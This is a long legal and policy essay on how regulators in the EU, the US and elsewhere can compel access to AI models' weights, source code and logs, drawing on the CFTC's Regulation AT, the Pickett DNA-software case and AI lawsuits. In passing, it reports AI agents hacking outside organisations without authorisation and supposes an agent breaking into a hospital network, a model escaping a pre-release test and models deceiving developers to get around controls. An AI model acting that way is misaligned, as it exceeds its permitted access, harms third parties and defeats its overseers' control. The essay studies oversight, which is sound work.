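Giancarlo also predicted that other US and foreign regulators would copy the rule. He was especially worried about China, which had tried to obtain source code from American technology firms over the US government's objections. When he asked staff whether the proposal undermined those objections, they said only that it fit the commission's mission of keeping markets orderly and safe.

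Nobody can know how many governments would have copied the CFTC's rule if it had taken effect, but some have sought source code without its example. Apple refused requests from China for its source code between 2014 and 2016, according to *Exclusive-India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul*, a January 2026 Reuters report by Kalra and Vengattil. The report mainly covers 83 security standards that Indian officials drafted in 2023, three years after the CFTC gave up its plan, and that the government was considering making compulsory. Under the standards, phone makers would assess the security of their own products, and Indian laboratories could check the results by reviewing the source code.

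Kalra and Vengattil based this on confidential government and industry documents and on four people who knew about the discussions. India's IT ministry denied that it was considering whether to seek source code, but did not comment on the documents. The government said its aim was to protect users from fraud and data breaches. Business Recorder's *India’s smartphone security proposal faces backlash over privacy concerns* (2026) reported that privacy advocates feared more surveillance.

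India evidently did not need an American precedent, but the companies' response gives Giancarlo some support. Their trade association, MAIT, told the ministry that source-code review was impossible because of secrecy and privacy, and that major countries in the EU, North America, Australia and Africa did not require it. An American rule, even one that applied only to trading firms, would have weakened this argument. A rule that covered 120 firms and required a vote for each demand would give little support to a government that wanted to review every phone, but that government could point out that the Americans had not let firms go to a judge first.

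### Why the rule failed

The source-code clause was one part of a large and unpopular rule. Critics of the 2015 draft said it would force thousands of firms to register with the CFTC, and that its three layers of risk controls were redundant and expensive. The 2016 draft reduced the layers to two and applied to far fewer firms, but the complaints continued. When the CFTC later summarised the 27 letters on that draft, it listed complaints about inflexible requirements, overlapping controls and costs. It did not mention source code, though it didn't present the list as complete.

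The commission could have handled the source-code clause separately. After the roundtable, several industry groups asked it to deal with risk controls first and leave other matters for later rules, according to a summary of the letters by DSG (2016). The summary also includes a suggestion to drop the source-code clause and finish the less controversial parts. The commission kept the clause in the main rule, and opposition to it endangered the other provisions.

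The November 2016 vote took place four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. The Risk Desk had expected Massad to remain chairman for years, but Giancarlo led the commission from 2017 to 2019, and it did not finish the rule. The commission voted to withdraw it on June 25, 2020, according to the date on the approved draft of the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020). Heath Tarbert, the new chairman, singled out the demand for source code without a subpoena as the most serious problem. Berkovitz (2020), one of the two commissioners who opposed the withdrawal, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading* that certain elements of the original rule "may have been a bridge too far", without saying which.

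The withdrawal was a policy decision, and no court ever ruled on Giancarlo's constitutional argument, so the legal question remains open. The commission also never used a special call to obtain code, so nobody found out whether doing so would have helped explain a disruption or led to a leak. The episode is better evidence of what companies will accept. Several industry groups were willing to preserve code and produce it under a subpoena, but they fought hard against a demand they could not contest.

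### Choices in drafting an AI inspection power

Legislators are in a stronger position than the CFTC was. Giancarlo argued that Congress, not an unelected agency, should decide whether the government may take valuable property without a legal proceeding. Granting the power by statute would meet that objection, and some AI laws already do this. Drafters still have to settle the questions that divided the commissioners, and several that trading software did not raise.

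The statute should specify what justifies a demand. The CFTC put its reasons for using special calls in an explanatory notice, which would not have limited a later commission. An AI law could list such grounds in its text, such as a serious incident or a test result the developer cannot explain. If legislators also want routine inspections before a model's release, they should provide for them separately, because those inspections require no suspicion and would affect every developer.

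The approval required can depend on how sensitive the material is. Staff could request test results and logs on their own authority, as they do with ordinary records. Examining the weights or running experiments on the model could require a vote by the agency's leaders, and the developer could have a few days to object before a judge. The delay would do little harm if the developer had to preserve everything relevant as soon as the demand arrived. In an emergency, a power to suspend the product would be more useful than faster access, since inspecting a large model is unlikely to produce answers within hours.

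In defining what the developer must preserve, an AI statute should explicitly name the weights, the system prompt, the tools, and the filters and their settings. If it borrowed the CFTC's definition of source code, lawyers could argue for months about whether weights were covered. That definition included parameters that a firm enters into its trading system, and engineers often call a model's weights its parameters. But the definition began with commands in a language that people can read, which weights are not, and training produces weights without anyone entering them.

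Storing old versions of the weights is fairly cheap. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Logs are harder to keep because they can be enormous and may contain private conversations. The drafter has to choose which logs developers must create and how long they must keep them. If the law only requires developers to keep whatever logs they already make, as section 1.84 did, a developer could avoid scrutiny by recording very little.

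The CFTC's draft gave inspectors a right to receive records and required firms to have systems that could display those records. That would not be enough to audit an AI model, because inspectors learn little from looking at weights. The statute should let them run the preserved version, test it without its filters and have a copy fine-tuned, or require the developer to do these things under their supervision.

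The law should also direct each demand to the company that holds the material. A hospital that uses another company's model can produce its own settings and logs, but not the weights. A rule like the CFTC's draft would make the hospital responsible for them anyway. A better law would let the agency demand the weights directly from the developer, which may require authority over companies it does not otherwise regulate.

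The statute should also set minimum terms for how inspectors handle a developer's material, regardless of what compensation the developer could claim after a leak. It could require inspectors to work at the developer's premises unless a judge allowed otherwise, and to return or destroy any copies by a fixed date. The agency could set stricter terms but not weaker ones.

Finally, the drafter must decide whether inspectors may pass what they find to prosecutors. If inspectors can share freely, developers will treat every inspection as a criminal investigation and involve their lawyers from the start. If they can never share, an inspector who discovered something like Volkswagen's defeat device could not tell prosecutors about it. A reasonable compromise is to let inspectors tell prosecutors that they have found evidence of a crime, but require prosecutors to subpoena the material itself.

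## Using the access powers in current AI law

The European Union can already require an AI developer to give officials access to its model's weights, but the United States has no law written for that purpose. American state laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and federal officials rely on general powers to investigate companies. In the cases made public so far, European and American authorities have asked for information and testimony rather than weights.

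### Who supervises what in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks. A system is a finished product that uses AI. The Act treats a system as high-risk if, for example, employers use it to sort job applications or it controls a safety feature of a regulated product.

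The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, supervise most high-risk systems. But under a 2026 amendment, set out in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises most systems built by the same company as the model they use. For example, the AI Office would supervise a recruitment tool that OpenAI sold based on its own model, but a national authority would supervise one that a recruitment company built on OpenAI's model.

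### Source code of high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the official text of the power over source code. Where its work requires it, a market surveillance authority can have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data that the maker used for training and testing. To get the source code as well, it must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

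1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. Tests, audits and checks based on the maker's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Suppose a recruitment tool rejects far more women than men with similar qualifications. The authority would start with the documentation and training data. If these did not explain the difference, it could submit pairs of applications identical except for the applicant's sex. If the tool still favoured men and the maker could not say why, the authority could ask for the code, which might contain a rule that penalises career breaks.

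But if the tool had learned the preference in training, the code would not show it, and Article 74 does not mention weights. An authority could argue that "source code" includes them, but the law's drafting history weakens that argument. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to replace "source code" in this clause with trained models and their parameters, but the final text kept "source code".

Authorities also have powers under general EU product law. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou describe some of them in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary. Officials can inspect premises without notice, buy a product under a cover identity, and take it apart to find out how it works. Contag and colleagues did something similar with Volkswagen's firmware. Buying a product to take it apart is less useful for AI that runs on the maker's servers, because the buyer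 receives only its outputs.

For now, authorities have little opportunity to use the source-code power. The same amending law delayed the high-risk requirements until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until the requirements apply, an authority can hardly claim that it needs the code to check whether a system meets them.

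### A last resort or too high a bar

The two conditions can be read as a sensible way to make source-code access a last resort. Most questions about a recruitment tool concern its decisions, which an authority can test without the code. The Volkswagen case also supports starting with tests. The second condition requires other methods to be exhausted *or* insufficient, so an authority does not have to try every conceivable test.

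The opposite reading is that authorities will rarely be able to meet the conditions. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou stress that an authority has to meet both, and that the Act gives no examples of when access is necessary. They think the power's value will depend on how easily authorities can use it. A maker with good lawyers could delay access by repeatedly proposing another test. The second condition also refers to checks based on the maker's own data and documentation, and such checks are of little use against a maker that cheats as Volkswagen did.

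Treating source-code access as a last resort seems the better reading of the law, provided that authorities use their other powers to test products independently. One clear discrepancy that the maker cannot explain should be enough to show that its documents are insufficient. The more serious weakness is that a trained model's source code may not answer the authority's question, even once the authority has met the conditions for access.

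### Evaluating general-purpose models

The AI Office has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, and they have applied since August 2, 2026. It usually begins with technical discussions with the developer. The European Commission calls these "a first tool of choice", though the Act does not require them.

The next step is a formal request for information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires developers to write, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. This power does not let officials test the model.

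For that, the AI Office needs the power in the European Commission's *Article 92*. After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, it can evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

- to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information from formal requests is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models

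The AI Office has to try information requests first only when it is checking compliance. For systemic risks, it could go straight to an evaluation, without waiting for an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes such an evaluation as following an alert, but Article 92 mentions the alert only as a particular example.

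Article 92 itself refers only to access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August. The Commission can ask for:

- the weights and source code
- access to the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
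- any level of access that the developer's own employees have

It can also specify how fast the model must run and how many queries it must handle. If necessary, it can keep the test questions secret by making the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do.

The regulation does not mention fine-tuning, but developers' employees do it routinely, so the Commission could probably ask for that too. It could then ask for everything in the earlier request for testing a model's hacking ability.

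A developer could object that the regulation goes beyond the Act, since Article 92 names source code but not weights. The objection seems weak because Article 92 gives access to the model, and the weights are the main part of it. But no court has yet decided the point.

### Penalties and appeals

A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

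The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for access restarts the five-year period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and initial evidence that the developer broke the rules. Some developers may fear this more than a fine, as Volkswagen seems to have feared losing its certificate.

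Under the EU's treaties, a developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU courts, but it must normally comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend the decision. This differs from both options in the argument over Regulation AT, the abandoned US rule on trading code, because the developer can put its case to a judge but the Commission does not have to wait for the outcome. The developer may therefore win only after evaluators have examined the model.

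### Inspecting systems and premises

The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises, set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. The Office can ask for information, including source code, by "simple request" or by decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. A decision is binding and must tell the company that it can go to the EU's Court of Justice. The two conditions for source code still apply in either case.

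Officials can also enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. Officials can inspect only premises in the EU, and an American developer may keep its weights elsewhere.

Two other provisions may be more useful for AI. One lets the Office order a company to give access to its system and explain it. The other lets the Office order a company to keep relevant data. Neither provision mentions source code or requires officials to exhaust other methods. The order to keep data could matter most in the first days after an incident, when a developer might otherwise replace the model or delete its logs.

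The amended Act also helps authorities investigate products that one company builds on another's model. If a hospital's supplier cannot explain a fault because it lies in the underlying model, the national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This is better than the CFTC's plan to make trading firms responsible for their suppliers' code.

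### Confidentiality

*Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities must also request only what is strictly necessary, keep the material secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion duty resembles the promise Giancarlo wanted from the CFTC and did not get. However, the Act does not require officials to examine sensitive material at the developer's premises.

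Article 78 controls how officials handle a secret, so it does not by itself entitle a developer to withhold one. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can still obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming that basic facts about a system are secret. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can make a company justify its secrecy claim for each document, and may treat a document as not confidential if the company does not.

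### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went to developers of general-purpose models, and that those with the most capable models received extra questions. Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Some recipients may have wrongly concluded from the title that they could choose not to answer. The new rules for AI systems make answers to simple requests optional, but Article 91 does not.

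In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests to two incidents in which agents had hacked outside organisations: the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

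By December 6 the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. So far, the AI Office has used milder measures first, moving from voluntary disclosure to formal questions. If the answers are inadequate, the next step would be an evaluation.

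A regulator may first have to show that the EU AI Act applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether it does. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not cover a model that escapes from a test before its release.

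The Commission has a reasonable answer. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. It would also be odd to require developers to control a model's risks only after the most dangerous tests were over. But a court might apply the text of the exclusion literally, in which case the EU's strongest access power would not cover models that developers keep for internal use.

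### American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and control catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

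A developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer can remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but must keep the full versions for five years. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

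SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect a model. They receive documents, which the developer writes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act's publication and reporting duties also don't cover model weights.

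Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could use documents and interviews to check whether a company followed its own procedures. But to check a claim that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, the auditor would have to test the model, perhaps with its filters off. The audit requirement does not settle which kind of access the auditor gets, and nobody has yet carried out an audit under this law.

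### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and lead it to change how it designs its models.

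The FTC can demand more than these reports suggest. The law on its civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, covers documents, electronic files, physical objects, written answers and testimony. Model weights are stored as electronic files, so the FTC could probably demand them if they were relevant. But the law does not expressly let investigators run a model on the developer's computers or have it fine-tuned. Without those rights, the FTC would need its own machines and a very secure place to keep the weights.

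A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to persuade a federal judge to enforce the demand. It must also relate to a possible unfair or deceptive practice, which would be easier to show for a false safety claim than for a dangerous ability that the developer had disclosed.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit when a government can demand source code from foreign companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, bars each country from requiring access to the source code of software owned by someone from another member country as a condition of importing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. Such clauses are meant to prevent measures like the one Indian officials have considered, which would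 require foreign phone makers to submit their code before selling a phone.

Under an exception in the same agreement, a regulator or court can require a company to preserve code and hand it over for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. The exception should cover an inquiry into one AI incident, but probably not a standing order to file all source code with a regulator.

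The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, limits its ban on demands for source code to mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, but it has no general exception for investigations. The EU's trade agreement with Japan bans demands for source code whether or not they are a condition of sale. It lists exceptions for courts and competition authorities but not for product regulators, who would have to rely on broader exceptions such as public safety.

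Ordinary source-code clauses probably do not protect a model's weights, because weights are not instructions and nobody writes them. The clauses also protect only foreign owners, so they would not stop an American regulator from examining an American developer's model.

Critics suspect that such commitments weakened the EU's AI Act. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a 2021 study for a German consumer organisation that they could restrict the EU's ability to hold AI companies accountable. The Act's source-code provision did become narrower after that. The Commission's original draft allowed access whenever it was necessary to check a high-risk system, and lawmakers later added the condition that other methods be exhausted first.

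The evidence that trade commitments caused the change is weak. When the Commission published the broader draft, the EU had already made its agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom, and it had no such agreement with the United States, where most leading developers are based. Concern about trade secrets is a better-documented explanation. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report objections based on intellectual property, including from Google and Microsoft, but do not mention trade agreements. AI legislation may even have influenced the EU's trade commitments, since its 2023 agreement with New Zealand includes an exception that lets regulators obtain source code to check compliance with their laws, including laws against bias.

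### One incident, three investigations

Suppose an American developer sells an AI agent in Europe and California. While working for a customer, the agent breaks into a hospital's network and disables some equipment, and a patient is injured. The developer blames a recent update to its safety filters and has already reversed it.

| | EU AI Office | California | Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
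| What it receives without asking | A report of the serious incident | A short report within 15 days | Nothing |
| What it could demand | Documents, logs, the weights and the ability to run the model | Under SB 53, nothing more; by subpoena, records relevant to a possible violation | Documents, files, written answers and testimony |
| Can it reach the weights? | Yes, expressly | Not under SB 53; perhaps by subpoena | Probably, if relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice |
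| How the developer can object | In the EU courts, normally while complying | In a state court, before handing over the material | To the agency, and then before a federal judge |

The AI Office could begin by requesting the agent's logs, its instructions, the filter settings and the developer's earlier test results. It could then demand access to the version involved and recreate the task. If the agent broke into a simulated hospital in 30 out of 200 attempts with the updated filters and 28 out of 200 with the old ones, the update would probably not be the main cause, and reversing it would have fixed very little. The developer's documents might not have shown this, even if the developer was honest.

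California's emergency office would learn when the incident happened, why it qualified for a report, and roughly what occurred. The attorney general could learn more by using the state's general power to subpoena records in an investigation. The records could reveal, for example, that the developer had skipped a test promised in its safety framework. That evidence would be enough to seek a penalty, but it would not show whether the agent was likely to do the same thing again.

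The FTC would be best placed to investigate what the developer had told its customers. If the developer's advertising said that the agent could not leave the systems assigned to it, investigators could demand internal messages and question executives about whether they knew this was false.

If the model had instead escaped from a test before its release, the EU's advantage would be less certain because of the exclusion for models in development. SB 53 covers internal use, so California would still receive a report if the developer lost control of the model and someone was injured. If nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report the escape. SB 53 covers harmless incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if they show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

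## Answering trade-secret objections and setting the terms of inspection

A developer that accepts an authority's power to inspect may still object that the inspection would expose its trade secrets. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, because competitors can then use it freely, but showing it to an inspector who has a duty to keep it secret does not. Companies regularly show confidential code to employees, suppliers and possible buyers who have signed agreements to keep it secret, and the code remains a trade secret.

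Inspection still carries risks for the owner. An inspector might leak or lose the material, and a court that punishes the inspector cannot make the information secret again. Even an honest inspector may remember a clever method and later work for a competitor. The risk grows with each inspection. Results from TrueAllele, the DNA program in the Pickett case, have come up in more than 50 criminal proceedings. If 50 of them had each involved an inspection with a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 40%.

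The harm from a leak depends on how much is still secret. The Hudson County Prosecutor's Office, which prosecuted Pickett, pointed out that Cybergenetics had already disclosed TrueAllele's algorithms, so only the code implementing them was secret. Perlin, Cybergenetics' co-founder, said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. Many competitors might therefore want the code, but a competitor could also build similar software without it.

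### The Pickett ruling

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people. One person died, and a bullet hit a ten-year-old girl in a car. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett took.

Conventional DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask. The samples from the revolver did not meet the criteria for that method, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele program linked Pickett to both the revolver and the mask, and did not link Ferrara to either. The prosecution therefore needed TrueAllele mainly for the DNA on the revolver.

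No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted it as reliable. Perlin testified for two days in April 2019. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and the records of how the company had designed, tested and corrected it. The judge postponed the argument at least seven times while the two sides tried to agree on terms. In June 2020 he refused the request, noting that the defence expert could view the code at the prosecutor's office and take notes.

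The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. Under its approach, the owner must first show that the material is a trade secret. The defendant then has to show a particular need for it, and the judge considers four things:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering the prosecution to try to produce the material, including how far expert testimony supports the request
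2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the owner's intellectual property
4. any other relevant facts that are unique to the case

Pickett satisfied the first part largely through a 24-page statement by Nathan Adams, the engineer who had found the undisclosed change in New York's FST program. In an earlier case about ballistics software, *State v. Ghigliotty*, the same court had set aside an order to disclose a company's algorithms because the defence had offered nothing concrete to show it needed them. Pickett's request was also specific, covering the version used in his case and its bug reports and change logs. On the third part, the judges noted that courts in civil suits often protect source code with confidentiality orders. TrueAllele was unusual because nobody can check a likelihood ratio against a true value, as one can check a breath test against a blood test.

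Prosecutors objected that the judges had relied on errors in other programs, many of which testing had found. They also feared that the ruling would spread to cases that didn't involve DNA. The Attorney General of New Jersey's *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* reports that within a month defence lawyers had cited it in two requests for source code unrelated to DNA. But these were only requests, and the first two parts of the test allow a judge to refuse one that is vague or has no expert support.

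Other courts have disagreed about access to TrueAllele's code. A federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered similar access a few weeks after the New Jersey ruling, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). The New York Appellate Digest reports that New York's highest court rejected a defendant's claim to the code in 2022, although three judges thought it was an open question whether the code could be provided under a protective order.

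On March 2, 2021, the appeal judges in Pickett's case refused to reconsider their ruling. Two days later, New Jersey's Supreme Court suspended it so that prosecutors could seek permission to appeal. Cen and colleagues count Pickett's case among the three TrueAllele cases in which a court ordered disclosure, but they do not report that anyone then inspected the code. The ruling is therefore useful for its reasoning about need and fair terms, but it does not show what an inspection would have found or whether those terms would have kept the code secret.

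### Two sets of inspection terms

By the time of the appeal, both sides accepted that a defence expert could see the code under a protective order. They disagreed about what the expert could do with it and what would happen if something went wrong.

| | Cybergenetics and the prosecution | The defence |
|---|---|---|
| Place | At first, wherever Cybergenetics chose; later, the prosecutor's office | Not fixed, but on an isolated computer supplied by Cybergenetics |
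| Supervision | At first, a company representative and constant video recording; later, supervision of some kind | None, according to the attorney general |
| Notes | Handwritten only, with no photographs or copies | Notes, excerpts and screenshots of relevant lines |
| Running the code | Not allowed | Use of "necessary software"; Adams wanted to compile and run the program |
| Consulting colleagues | No email during the review | Allowed with people who accepted the same terms |
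| Liability | An automatic $1,000,000 for any mishandling, even if merely negligent, and $3,000,000 of insurance | Civil and criminal penalties for wilful violations, as well as any other legal remedy |
| Conflicts of interest | No developing competing software, and no commercial, research or employment interest in it | The same, but without the ban on research interests |

The isolated computer protects the code and hardly affects the review. The same is true of Cybergenetics' ban on phones and storage devices, and of the rule against experts who work for a competitor.

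The ban on running the code does little except make the review worse. Running it on the same isolated computer would not take any code out of the room, and it would let the expert check whether a suspicious line changed a result. Perlin had estimated that reading the code would take eight years, and the judges held this against him because it suggested that an expert who could only read the code would not get far.

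Requiring handwritten notes slows copying, but limiting the number of lines an expert can take away would do so more directly. The judges quoted two specialists in software lawsuits, who wrote that modern source code "was never intended to be handwritten even by the original programmer".

Supervision can prevent theft, but it matters who does it. A Cybergenetics employee watching the expert would see which parts of the code interested the defence, and Perlin was the prosecution's main witness. The company's first draft of the inspection terms would also have given it the expert's notes. Prosecutors later dropped that condition, the substantial inspection fees and the requirement that the company's lawyers be present.

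The ban on research interests could exclude academics who study DNA software, who are among the people best able to review it.

The automatic penalty is the hardest term to defend. An expert with a 1% chance of misplacing a page of notes would face an expected cost of $10,000, and the penalty might ruin them even if nobody else saw the page. Adams did not believe any expert would accept the liability terms. Cybergenetics had reason to worry that a contempt fine would not make up for a serious leak, but the defence's draft left it free to sue for its actual losses.

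The attorney general complained that a protective order "that offers no protections" was inadequate in a competitive market. The judges replied that they had found no other case with disclosure terms as rigid as these. They pointed to a model order for patent suits from the federal court in northern California, which has no financial penalty and lets the parties print parts of the code. But it also keeps the code on a computer with no network connection in a secured room, forbids electronic copies, and allows the owner to watch for unauthorised copying. The model order therefore supports the defence on liability, but gives the company a good argument against screenshots.

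The judges left the final terms to the trial judge and told him to remain available to enforce them.

### Whether disclosure takes property

Some owners argue that forced disclosure is unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the same rule binds the states. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose.

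Monsanto had given the EPA safety data in order to sell pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court held that whether this was a taking depended on what the government had promised when it received the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so publishing that data or using it for a competitor's application could be a taking. Companies that submitted data after the 1978 law knew what the agency might do with it and had no such claim. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only seek compensation afterwards, not block the law.

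Tobacco companies did block a disclosure law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required them to list each brand's ingredients and had let officials publish the lists. A federal appeals court ruled that this would take the companies' secret recipes without compensation. A state therefore cannot count on the reasoning about Monsanto's later data to justify every disclosure it requires as a condition of sale.

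Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar argument in December 2025 against a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. The ruling was preliminary and did not settle the constitutional claim.

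All three disputes were about publishing the information or letting competitors benefit from it. The argument is much weaker against a confidential inspection, because competitors still cannot use the secret. It would become stronger if officials promised secrecy and then published the material or shared it with a rival. Clear rules on handling the material help both sides, because they reduce the harm and the owner knows what to expect.

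A developer might also object to inspectors entering its premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took property when it gave union organisers a right to enter farms. But the Court added that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, because governments can require access in return for benefits such as permits. This exception fits an AI licensing scheme better than a law that requires inspections without granting developers anything in return.

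### Inspections in lawsuits against AI companies

Civil courts have begun to apply protective orders to AI, mostly for data and logs. No court in the suits Cen and colleagues describe ordered a company to hand over the weights of a large language model.

In 2024, book authors suing OpenAI in California agreed with the company that their representatives would examine its training data at its offices, on a secured computer without internet access. These terms resemble the model order for patent suits.

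The New York Times and other newspapers, which are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, received access to two virtual machines on which they could search OpenAI's training data for their articles. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the file names or folder structure, so the newspapers could not rely on the recovered data to trace their articles. The newspapers blamed the engineers, while OpenAI said the newspapers had mishandled the system.

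Afterwards the newspapers asked OpenAI to confirm or deny nearly 500 million statements, and OpenAI objected to the burden. The parties agreed on searches for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This method gives OpenAI more of the work but can miss paraphrased articles.

In the same case, OpenAI argued that keeping ChatGPT's logs would violate its users' privacy. In May 2025 a judge ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats users had deleted themselves. The parties agreed to end the general order that September, and in December the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs. That sample is probably enough for the newspapers to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, even without users' names.

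A plaintiff also has to know what to ask for. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors, a Meta witness testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from a library of pirated books. Logs of the downloads turned up in April 2025. The plaintiffs learned about an internal database of training-data decisions only because a document they had received linked to it. The judge allowed further searches in November 2025, five months after ruling for Meta on the main copyright question.

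In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims Workday's screening software discriminates. When the plaintiffs asked for the data used to test the software for bias, Workday replied that the software was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The court accepted this, although Workday's fact sheet said the company had tested for bias. Workday also said applicant records belonged to the employers who used its software, and the employers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday.

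Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for such disputes. The judge first asks whether the plaintiff needs more access to prove the claim, and whether the claim could succeed with access to everything the company has. The judge then divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk, and compares the result with the same ratio for the least access that would reproduce the basic claim. Benefit is what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access independently, and risk reflects both the size and the likelihood of a possible loss. Finally, the company can offer a substitute that is equally useful and has at least as high a ratio.

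To illustrate the second step with invented figures, suppose that sending questions to a model would reproduce the claim, with a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $20,000. The ratio of benefit to risk is 10. The plaintiff wants to examine the weights instead, which must beat that ratio. The benefit is the $50 million it would cost to recreate the weights. If a leak would cost the company $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, the risk is $10 million and the ratio is 5, so the request fails. If stricter terms cut the chance to 0.1%, the ratio rises to 50 and the request passes.

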